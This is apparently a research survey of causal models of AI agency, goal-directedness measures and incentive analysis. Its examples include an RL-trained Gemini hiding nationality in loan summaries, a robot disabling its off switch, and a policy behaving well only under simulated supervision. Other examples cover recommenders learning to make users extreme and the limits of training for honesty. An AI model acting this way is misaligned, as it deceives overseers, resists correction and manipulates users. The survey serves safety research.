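*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition to propose a graded notion called functional agency. The system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The lowest of three levels is contextual adaptation, which the paper attributes to language models. A robotic gripper that updates its own parameters is one level higher, and people, who can also change how they learn, are at the top. This ranking is a judgement, not an experimental result, and it is a poor guide to how well each system adapts, since a model that reads about a change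 may respond faster than a gripper that has to practise.

One experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes close to testing adaptation in context. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moved through text versions of small mazes. In one set, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to collect a key first. It collected the key and reached the goal every time. In another set, there was a key but no door, and the model picked up the key in only 17% of runs. The weights were the same in both sets, so the model was responding to whether the key was useful.

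The model adapted only partly. When it made a suboptimal move in the mazes without a door, it moved towards the useless key 75% of the time. In a third set of mazes, which had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. A modeller could also treat the door as something the model observes, in which case its decision rule never changed.

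### The intentional stance and compression

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals when this helps us predict what it will do, which he called taking the intentional stance. For example, we can usually predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees. The prediction fails when someone modifies the heater, and Kenton and colleagues use this kind of case to decide whether something is an agent. They describe their definition as either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how one interprets Dennett.

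In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent or a device, based only on its behaviour. They describe a device directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises.

In a simplified version, suppose a mouse can see the cheese and chooses left or right in ten different layouts. If it is a device, assume that each of its ten responses was equally likely to be left or right. If it is an agent, assume that it is equally likely to seek cheese or avoid it. The mouse heads for the cheese in all ten layouts. The probability of this is 1/1,024 if the mouse is a device and 1/2 if it is an agent, so if the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the odds are now 512 to 1 that it is an agent. With only one layout, the probability is 1/2 either way, and the observer learns nothing.

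The case of one layout illustrates Kenton and colleagues' first objection. They interpret the definition as a test of whether an objective gives a shorter description of the behaviour, but an objective cannot shorten the description of a single choice between left and right. An experimenter can still move the cheese and see whether the mouse learns a new rule. Their second objection is that the calculation uses only what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent because the rock happens to be the right size.

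The two approaches also give different answers for the frozen policy that heads for visible cheese. After ten layouts, the calculation strongly favours calling it an agent, but under the adaptation definition it isn't one without its training process. The first verdict is more useful for predicting the policy in familiar mazes and requires no interventions, but it would mislead someone who is about to reverse the controls.

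Kenton and colleagues compare two other proposals with their own. Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. This definition does not specify which part of the system is the agent. Garrabrant (2021) describes agents as ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future. This matches the mechanised graph, where the edges from X̃ and Ũ to D̃ run against the order of events within a trial.

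### Which variables the modeller includes

Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the same object can be a decision, a utility or neither. A designer draws a blueprint B for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer T from it, and the reading is either correct or not, C. The object-level graph is B → T → C. Three modellers include different variables:

| Variables included | What the modeller finds | Decision | Utility |
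|---|---|---|---|
| B, T and C | The designer changes the blueprint if builders interpret blueprints differently, or if the temperature scale changes | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| T and C | A different scale leads to a different thermometer | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| B and T | The designer changes the blueprint if builders interpret blueprints differently | Blueprint | Thermometer |

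These results are consistent because T̃ means different things in the first two models. In the first, T̃ is the way builders turn a blueprint into a thermometer, which doesn't depend on the temperature scale. The second model leaves out the blueprint, so T̃ is the overall distribution of thermometers and includes the designer's response to the scale.

All three modellers find an agent, but leaving out variables can also hide one. If a model of the mouse contains only D, D̃ has no other mechanism to respond to, so the procedure finds no agent.

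Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency is relative in this way. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Each one depends on a choice by the observer:

- Boundary: we can count a stick as part of the person who is using it, or as part of the environment.
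- Source of action: here they rely on Kenton and colleagues, whose method depends on the choice of variables.
- Goal: we can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having exactly that goal.
- Adaptation: a fixed policy adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if it always gives the same output for the same input.

The last item also causes the disagreement about language models. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a frame to future work.

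Relative judgements can still be right or wrong. Two experimenters who agree on the variables and interventions should find the same agents, just as two people who use the same frame of reference should measure the same speed for a car. The purpose of the analysis also limits the choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include the parts of the environment they are concerned about, so someone who wants to know whether a recommender system steers its users' preferences has to include those preferences.

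### Where mechanisms begin

Ryan Carey objected that physical systems don't come divided into object-level variables and mechanisms, and Everitt replied that repetition supplies the division. This works for a mouse that learns only between trials, but people can change their policy in the middle of an episode.

Suppose a commuter hears in the morning that a bridge has closed and decides to take the tunnel from now on. If an episode lasts a day, an event in today's episode has changed today's decision rule. Representing this would require an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism, which the framework forbids. The modeller can instead treat the news as an observation, with a fixed rule that covers both an open and a closed bridge, or use shorter episodes, so that the news came in an earlier one and the commuter has adapted since.

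The same choice applies to language models. If an episode is a whole conversation, every message is an observation and the decision rule is fixed. If each reply is its own episode, the model adapts to earlier messages much as the mouse adapts to earlier trials. Either choice is acceptable, but a claim that a model is or isn't an agent is incomplete unless it specifies the length of an episode.

Researchers have also found it hard to distinguish mechanisms from object-level variables. Kenton and colleagues say that a 2021 paper by Langlois and Everitt caused some confusion by drawing a policy, which is a mechanism, as an object-level variable.

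### Agents with a constant utility

Even a rock counts as an agent with a constant utility. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that describing something this way produces no false predictions, but also no informative ones.

They therefore define a non-trivial agent, which must also behave differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. In symbols, for a variable S, there must be two settings c and c′ such that

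Pr(S | pa, c) ≠ Pr(S | pa, c′),

where the mechanism of S responds to each setting in its usual way. The rock and the mouse that was born turning right fail this condition, and the learning mouse meets it. The condition compares behaviour and not parameters, so a neural network that ends up with different weights but behaves in the same way doesn't meet it.

This excludes systems that never respond, but it still allows a constant utility. The learning mouse is a non-trivial agent for a constant utility because its behaviour changes and every rule it could adopt is a best response. The placement of the cheese also counts as a non-trivial agent if an experimenter bases it on how slippery the floor is. Kenton and colleagues' test for terminal edges excludes the cheese placement.

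### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues call their graded measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility U, it is

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[Σ (ln π′(d | pa) − ln(1/n))],

where the sum runs over the decisions, n is the number of options at each, and the expectation is over what happens under the actual policy π. The comparison policies π′ each achieve some level of expected utility and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, they choose each act d with a probability proportional to exp(β × E[U | d, pa]). The number β represents competence: at zero the choice is random, and higher values favour the better acts more strongly.

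Suppose a mouse sees the cheese and heads for it 90% of the time, with a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is ln 3, which gives a predicted probability of 3/(3 + 1/3) = 0.9 of heading for the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.33. Random guessing gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the score is about 0.37, nearly twice the score of 0.19 for the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time.

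A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently finding it. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, and any policy scores zero for a utility it can't influence. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, reaching 6.9 for ten choices between two options.

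When the utility is unknown, one can try many utilities and take the highest score. In the cliff experiment, this score stayed high even when the goal covered more squares. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour well.

This flexibility makes the choice of variables important again. If the utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because its "goal" can be to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful.

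They also prove that if a set of intermediate variables d-separates the decisions from a target, the policy is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variables as towards the target. An agent that pursues an outcome next week must therefore also appear to pursue some state of the world tomorrow. An observer can find evidence of a goal without waiting a week, but can't tell from the goal-directedness score whether the agent values tomorrow's state for its own sake. The experiments that identify terminal edges can determine this.

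### Whether language models use their abilities

A low score can mean that a system isn't pursuing a goal or that it isn't capable of reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

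Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Picking blocks at random would give an average height of 15 cm, and the model measures blocks well enough to reach 17.4 cm. If it builds a 16.2 cm tower, its score is (16.2 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers first gave it each part of the task separately, such as finding the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully.

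Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects the model and not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did much worse than its abilities would have allowed.

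These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The method also assumes that a small task takes less motivation than a large one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have learned in training to keep its answers short, in which case taking few measurements might serve a goal other than the one in the prompt.

### Looking inside the model

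Researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B in mazes and also tried to find out what the model believed about its surroundings. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time in 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% in 15 by 15 grids. A wrong move could mean that the model wasn't pursuing the goal, or that it was mistaken about where things were.

To tell these apart, they trained a second, small network (a probe) to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activations. The probe was right for about 70% of squares. It usually placed the goal and the model's own position in roughly the right area, but was much less accurate about walls. The researchers calculated the best move on this decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the map, so many of the errors may have come from an inaccurate picture of the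 maze.

A wrong move can also match the map by luck, because there are only four directions and more than one can be optimal. And a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used it, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a maze in which the goal or the model's position was different. This affected its moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probe had worked, had no effect. The researchers therefore consider a causal link between the decoded maps and the model's behaviour unproven.

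### Whether goals can be measured objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any of these methods measures a property of the system itself. They think a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

In one of their technical examples, the maze contains no cheese, so wandering at random pursues cheese as well as any other policy. MEG is then zero for every policy, which seems right for a measure of evidence but doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They concede that conditioning on abilities, as Everitt and colleagues do, might deal with several of these cases.

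They also object to looking for goals inside a network. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different means, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may search for cheese while representing only something yellow. To show the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a probe to identify a network's task from its weights. The probe did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence against the maze study, where the probe used the activations of a single model rather than the weights of many.

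The objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that heads for cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food. Adaptation experiments can narrow this down. If someone replaces the cheese with bread and the mouse loses interest, it wasn't after just any food. But one can always describe the goal more finely, and no finite set of experiments excludes every alternative. An experimenter can only distinguish between goals that differ in the variables of the model.

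Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers make their assumptions explicit. They would prefer to run realistic simulations with several agents and watch how goal-directed behaviour develops, without first defining a goal. They admit that this approach also has a problem, because to stay relevant a simulation has to anticipate how people will use AI systems.

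## Reading an AI system's incentives from the graph

Developers who are still designing a system have no behaviour to measure, but they can ask what the planned training would reward. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give criteria that answer part of this question from a causal influence diagram, without probabilities or payoffs. The criteria apply to diagrams with a single decision, though that decision can stand for the choice of a whole policy. They can mislead when mechanisms have causes that the diagram leaves out, and a mechanised graph shows those causes.

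### Response incentives

An agent has a response incentive on a variable X if every optimal policy responds to X, meaning that some intervention on X would change the decision in at least one situation. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university's computer program that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade through the quality of education, but gender doesn't affect the grade.

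The graphical test has two steps:

1. Delete the information edge from any observation that is d-separated from the agent's downstream utilities, given the decision and the other observations.
2. Look for a directed path from X to the decision in the graph that remains.

The first step deletes the edge from gender, which doesn't help predict the grade. The path Race → High school → Predicted grade remains, so the diagram allows a response incentive on race, even though the program is never given race as an input. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on race exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that some applicant would get a different prediction if their race had been different. Hiding the high school from the program removes the path. But the program could then predict better if it had applicants' race, so the developers would also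 have to watch for new inputs that correlate with race.

A response incentive is about the value of a variable in a particular case, while an edge into D̃ is about a mechanism. The mouse that sees the cheese has a response incentive on the cheese's position, but its best rule doesn't depend on how often the cheese is on the right. The mouse that can't see or smell the cheese has no such incentive, but its best rule does depend on that frequency.

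### Instrumental control incentives

The second kind of incentive concerns variables that the agent can influence. For example, a recommender chooses between a calm feed and a heated feed for users who start out with moderate opinions. The calm feed leaves their opinions unchanged, and the heated feed makes half of them extreme. With some invented numbers, the clicks per session are:

| User's opinion after seeing the feed | Calm feed | Heated feed |
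|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5 | 4 |
| Extreme | 8 | 8 |

If the developers reward real clicks, the calm feed earns 5 and the heated feed earns 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, so the best policy is to show the heated feed. If users got the heated feed but had the opinions they would have had after the calm one, expected clicks would fall from 6 to 4, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

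In general, write U(X_d) for the utility the agent would get if X responded as though the decision had been d, while the other effects of the actual decision stayed the same. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some d and some observations pa, every optimal policy satisfies

E[U(X_d) | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision to a utility through X. The user's original opinion doesn't meet this condition because no path leads to it from the decision, even though the recommender might benefit from changing it.

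Side effects don't meet the condition either. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. The fire affects the car, but the car doesn't affect Bob's utility, so he has no incentive to control what happens to it.

As with d-separation, a path shows only that an incentive is possible. The criterion also can't compare the strength of different incentives.

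### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. In the diagram, the user's original opinion H₁ affects both the model M and the later opinion H₂. The recommender sees M and chooses a feed D, which also affects H₂. The utility U, the predicted number of clicks, depends on M and D. No arrow leaves H₂, so the diagram shows no incentive to change the user's opinion.

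This works as intended if the predictions are about the original user. A moderate user would click 5 times on the calm feed and 4 times on the heated one, so the recommender shows the calm feed. Everitt and colleagues add that the predictions must not include the effect of opinions that changed along the way. One solution they suggest is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own.

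Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly fit user models to past clicks, and that this can reverse the conclusion. In past sessions with the heated feed, half of the users became extreme. A model given only a user's original opinion would therefore predict 6 clicks for that feed. The recommender would choose it, as it did when the developers rewarded real clicks.

We can check that users' reactions are a cause of this choice. If the heated feed no longer made anyone extreme, and the developers collected new data and repeated the training, the model would predict 4 clicks for the heated feed and the recommender would switch to the calm one. The mechanised graph therefore contains the path

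H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃,

where H̃₂ is the way users' opinions react to a feed, Ũ is the formula for predicted clicks, and D̃ is the recommender's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as a sign that the recommender influences users in a goal-directed way, because its policy adapts to how they are influenced.

The two versions of the recommender have the same ordinary diagram, so no test that uses only that diagram can tell them apart. The formal criterion is still correct for the fitted version. Once the click formula is fixed, changing a user's opinion in a particular session doesn't change the predicted clicks, so there is no instrumental control incentive. But this doesn't rule out the possibility that training will favour feeds that change people's opinions.

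But the path doesn't show which way the system adapts. If the developers surveyed users and deducted points from feeds that had made people extreme, the click formula would again depend on how users react, and the graph would have the same path. This recommender, though, would learn to avoid changing opinions. A modeller who finds a path from H̃₂ to D̃ still has to work out, by calculation or experiment, what the system does in response.

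### When to trust the plain criteria

Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis can be trusted only when every mechanism with an incoming arrow belongs to a decision. The same extra condition applies to converting a mechanised graph into an ordinary diagram and back, since the conversion would lose the edge H̃₂ → Ũ.

Nobody seems to have measured how many deployed systems satisfy the rule. Kenton and colleagues say that independence among these mechanisms is often not an unreasonable assumption, but they also say that the practice that breaks it in recommenders is common. The source of a system's reward is probably a better guide to whether it satisfies the rule than any overall frequency. A fixed game score doesn't depend on how players react, so it causes no problem. A score that developers fit to people's behaviour is suspect if the system's earlier outputs could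 have changed that behaviour. The same applies to language models trained on a model of human ratings if their answers can influence the raters' standards.

Developers can ask whether they would have ended up with a different scoring formula if people had reacted differently to the system's outputs. If so, the ordinary diagram isn't enough. It can also mislead by leaving out an agent, as in the actor-critic puzzle in the next section.

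### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training objective that excludes any benefit the agent gains by changing "delicate" variables. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberately influencing it could easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since a developer may have no acceptable way to rank them.

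The method compares each action a with a default action ā. It scores a by the utility it would produce if the delicate variables Z developed as they would have done under ā:

score(a) = U(a, Z_ā).

In the recommender example, let the calm feed be the default and the user's opinion be the delicate variable. The heated feed then scores 4, because the calculation uses the moderate opinion the user would have had after the calm feed. The calm feed scores 5, so the recommender chooses it.

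The click formula should therefore take the user's current opinion as an input, so that the developers can keep that opinion fixed when they compare feeds. If they fit the formula to data that includes current opinions, they can learn the separate values of 4 and 8 for the heated feed, which stay the same when more or fewer users become extreme. But the developers have to observe opinions to do this, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that psychological states can be hard to observe.

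They suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate variables would have developed:

- simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy
- use a rule for how the variables normally change
- keep the variables at their current values.

The third option covers the user model in *Agent Incentives* if the developers freeze a model of the user's original preferences. Whichever option they choose, the estimate must not depend on the action being scored, or the incentive would return.

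In one example, a robot can reach ice cream by a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is standing in the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective treats the person's position as fixed when it plans, so it doesn't plan to move them and takes the long path. It still responds to where the person is. If it makes random moves 10% of the time and pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path.

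Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Every few steps, the training procedure copied the most successful recommenders and discarded the least successful. Scoring the recommenders with a path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed users the same topics more often.

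The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variables are also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say stability is hard to prove. Experiments also generally can't identify path-specific effects that extend beyond one time step, so developers need a simulator or further assumptions to measure these effects.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

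Kenton and colleagues suggest that mechanised models could extend incentive analysis to dependent mechanisms, but leave this to future work. More recent experiments with language models are a close parallel, although they don't use mechanised graphs. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system to maximise only the reward for its current step, to which an overseer adds approval for actions that seem likely to be useful later. Using the criterion from *Agent Incentives*, they prove that the system has a control incentive on the current step's state, reward and approval, but not on later states or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has incentives on all of them.

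In one test, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made each decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass on nationality through subtle changes in the summary. With the one-step method, changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

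The researchers then replaced the overseer's approval with an outcome. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval for the summary. The hidden use of nationality returned, even though training still optimised only one step. In a mechanised graph, the way the frozen model reacts to summaries is now a cause of the approval formula. The recommender with a fitted click model has the same structure. A modeller could also add the frozen model's decision to the ordinary diagram, where the usual criterion would find a path through it.

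Even with an overseer's approval, the system has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action. Farquhar and colleagues say the method can't prevent cheating that takes one step, such as telling users what they want to hear.

### When a person can override the agent

A robot can go straight to a goal worth 10, but a supervisor stops it half the time and it then gets nothing. It can also take a detour to disable its off switch and then reach the goal, for a net reward of 8. The direct route earns 5 on average, so a robot that maximises its actual reward disables the switch. A robot that ignores the supervisor values the direct route at 10, so it leaves the switch alone.

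*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds a function P(a | π, s) to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The function gives the probability that action a is carried out when the agent has policy π and is in state s. This action can differ from the one the agent chose because of human intervention, a safety constraint or damaged hardware.

Their diagram shows the policy as a decision node with an information edge from this function, which could suggest that the agent sees the modification when it acts. Kenton and colleagues redraw the diagram to separate what the agent observes from what its training responds to. The agent observes the state and makes a choice D, a new variable X represents the action carried out, and X affects the next state. No information edge runs from X to D, because the agent doesn't know whether the supervisor will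 intervene this time. The mechanism X̃ describes how the supervisor tends to intervene, and an edge X̃ → D̃ shows that training can adapt the decision rule to that tendency.

Kenton and colleagues draw this edge because they assume that the agent learns a best response. Langlois and Everitt's results show that some common learning methods don't:

| Learning method | Adapts to overrides? | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
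|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Only to later ones | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two columns come from experiments in small grid worlds. In the second, drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random.

The methods differ in what they assume will happen next. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as though the best available action will follow it, so it learns the policy that would be optimal without overrides. Virtual Sarsa instead uses the next action that the policy would choose, and empirical Sarsa uses the one actually carried out. Evolution strategies try variations of the policy and favour those with a higher total reward.

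For Q-learning, then, the edge X̃ → D̃ should be absent, even though the s-reachability test would include it. Developers can use this to train a system that doesn't resist interruption. But if they model damage to the system as an override, the system will ignore that damage too. They can avoid this by modelling the whisky's effects as part of the environment instead.

Langlois and Everitt also allow the override to depend on the whole policy, for example when a supervisor tests it in simulation before letting it act. In one such experiment, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well only in the simulation. A mechanised graph of this case needs an edge D̃ → X̃. With that edge, the condition for trusting the plain criteria no longer holds, and the agent can influence outcomes through its decision rule.

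### From incentives to intentions

An incentive is a property of all optimal policies, but a system follows only one policy. Ward and colleagues therefore ask which outcomes gave the agent a reason to choose its policy π over some alternative π̂. The agent intends a set of outcomes if guaranteeing them would make the alternative at least as good:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with those outcomes fixed as they would be under π].

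Both the set of outcomes and the set of situations in which they are fixed must be as small as possible, so that irrelevant side effects don't count.

The recommender that earns real clicks gets 6 by showing the heated feed. If it showed the calm feed but users still developed the opinions the heated feed would have given them, it would get 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5. The calm feed would then be at least as good, so the recommender intends to make users extreme. Bob doesn't intend to destroy Alice's car, because guaranteeing its destruction wouldn't get him the insurance money.

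An agent can have several reasons for one action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and she would keep the money if she gained only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing one of these outcomes would still leave her other reasons for giving, so the definition allows an outcome to be intended as part of a larger set. Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He didn't intend this death, because in his own causal model the pedestrian and his uncle were different people.

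Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through the outcome's variable to its utility. This is the same criterion as for an instrumental control incentive, so it has the same problem with the fitted click model. The ordinary diagram has no path through the user's later opinion, so it rules out any intention to change that opinion.

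Their behavioural test, which guarantees an outcome and checks whether the policy changes, can give a different answer. If half the users became extreme whichever feed they saw, a refitted click model would predict 6.5 clicks for the calm feed and 6 for the heated one. The recommender would switch to the calm feed, which counts as evidence of intent. If the developers didn't refit the model, the recommender would keep showing the heated feed. The proof that the two definitions agree assumes the agent always optimises the same utility, and refitting the click model changes that utility.

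Ward and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 would pursue an intermediate goal. They told it to make the user say "banana" and said that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at monkeys and, once the user had said "monkey", hinted at bananas. By their definition, it intended both outcomes. This is limited evidence, because the prompt named the intermediate step and told the model to reason about how to reach its goal.

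In another of their examples, a video recommender can always keep a user watching, either by matching the user's taste or by showing addictive content. Both policies are optimal, so an analysis of incentives can't predict which one training will produce.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. No training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. The developers can't observe whether the sun was shining, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training reward. A system that reports its own beliefs can earn the same reward throughout training as one that gives the answers people would judge to be true.

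## When several agents act as one

Some reinforcement learning systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. In the simple version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the actor tries only to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic tries only to predict accurately. Neither has reward as its utility or seems to have an incentive to influence the world to get reward, but the system as a whole clearly pursues it.

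### The actor and the critic

The diagram has six variables:

- A is the actor's action.
- S is the state that results from the action.
- R is the reward, which depends on the state.
- Q is the critic's list of predictions, one for each action.
- Y = Q(A) is the prediction for the chosen action, and is the actor's utility.
- W = −(R − Y)² is the critic's utility, which is highest when the prediction matches the reward.

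Suppose the system is a recommender that chooses between a calm and a heated feed and gets a reward of 1 for a click. Suppose also that 20% of users hold extreme opinions after the calm feed and 60% after the heated one, and that extreme users click with probability 0.9 and moderate users with probability 0.4. The chance of a click is then 0.5 for the calm feed and 0.7 for the heated one. These are also the critic's best predictions, so the actor chooses the heated feed.

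Since the actor just follows advice, a modeller might draw it as a chance variable and treat the critic as the only agent. The only path from the critic's decision to its utility is then Q → Y → W. The user's opinion S and the reward R aren't on this path, so the diagram shows no instrumental control incentive on either. The modeller would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence S or R. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this example in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis.

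The procedure for discovering agents gives a different diagram. If the heated feed stopped making anyone extreme, the critic would lower its prediction for that feed from 0.7 to 0.4, so there is an edge S̃ → Q̃. If an experimenter kept the predictions at 0.5 and 0.7 despite this change, the actor would still choose the heated feed, so there is no edge S̃ → Ã. The actor does respond to changes in the critic, so there is an edge Q̃ → Ã. The terminal edges are Ỹ → Ã and W̃ → Q̃, so the procedure finds two agents with different utilities.

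This corrects the diagram but doesn't explain the system's incentives. The usual criterion applies only to diagrams with a single decision, and there is still no path through S when each agent is analysed separately. Kenton and colleagues say that such systems need a concept of incentive that covers the influence two agents exert together. They also draw a coarser diagram, A → S → R, in which one agent chooses A to maximise R. By the usual criterion, this agent has incentives on both the state and the reward, as expected. They describe this diagram as accurate, but don't show why a modeller may replace two agents with one.

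### Abstracting a mechanised model

Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing argument by extending causal abstraction to mechanised models. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple, high-level causal model faithfully summarises a detailed, low-level one. The modeller first matches each high-level variable with one or more low-level variables. The modeller can leave out some low-level variables but can't match any of them with more than one high-level variable.

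The modeller then specifies a value mapping τ and an intervention mapping ω. The value mapping translates low-level outcomes into high-level ones, for example by turning a thousand ballots into one election result. The intervention mapping translates settings of the low-level mechanisms into settings of the high-level ones, but it doesn't have to cover every low-level intervention.

With an asterisk for the high-level model, the consistency condition is

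Pr(τ(V) | do(ỹ)) = Pr(V* | do(ω(ỹ))).

The left side is the result of intervening on the detailed system, letting the agents adapt, and summarising the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the intervention and using only the simple model. The two sides must agree for every intervention that ω covers, and when nobody intervenes. If there are several equilibria, each side is a set of distributions, and the sets must be equal. The abstraction is strong if every setting of a high-level mechanism is the translation of some low-level setting.

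For the recommender, the high-level model keeps only the action, the state and the reward, and both mappings simply copy values. We can compare the two models under a few interventions:

| Intervention | Critic's predictions (calm, heated) | Actor chooses | A reward-maximiser chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.7 | Heated | Heated |
| Heated feed makes nobody extreme | 0.5, 0.4 | Calm | Calm |
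| Extreme users never click | 0.32, 0.16 | Calm | Calm |

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree in general (their Proposition 17). The one-agent model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the actor and critic, and its agent plays a best response with the reward as its utility. In the proof, the actor picks the action with the highest prediction, and each prediction equals the expected reward, so the actor maximises expected reward. The modeller can therefore apply the incentive criterion to the path A* → S* → R*, which shows that the recommender can have an incentive to change users' opinions.

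The high-level model has no variable for the critic, so predicting the effect of tampering with the critic requires the two-agent model. For example, if someone made the critic predict 0.9 for the calm feed, the actor would switch to that feed and get fewer clicks.

The proof also assumes that the critic's predictions are correct for every action, including those the actor never takes. Best response alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the actor always shows the calm feed and the critic predicts 0.3 for the heated one. The critic is never penalised for this mistake, and the actor has no reason to switch, so both are playing a best response. But the system gets a click half the time when it could get one 70% of the time. A trained actor-critic system will act like a single reward-maximiser only if the actor tries both feeds often enough for the critic to learn about them.

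### Goals as functions

The high-level recommender has no separate utility node because its utility is a function of R*. Jørgensen and colleagues define all utilities this way. In their example, one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. If each had its own utility node, one node might always be the negative of the other. This relationship would be logical, not causal, and nobody could change one node without changing the other. With a single node for the number of bicycles, each agent's utility is a different function of the same variable.

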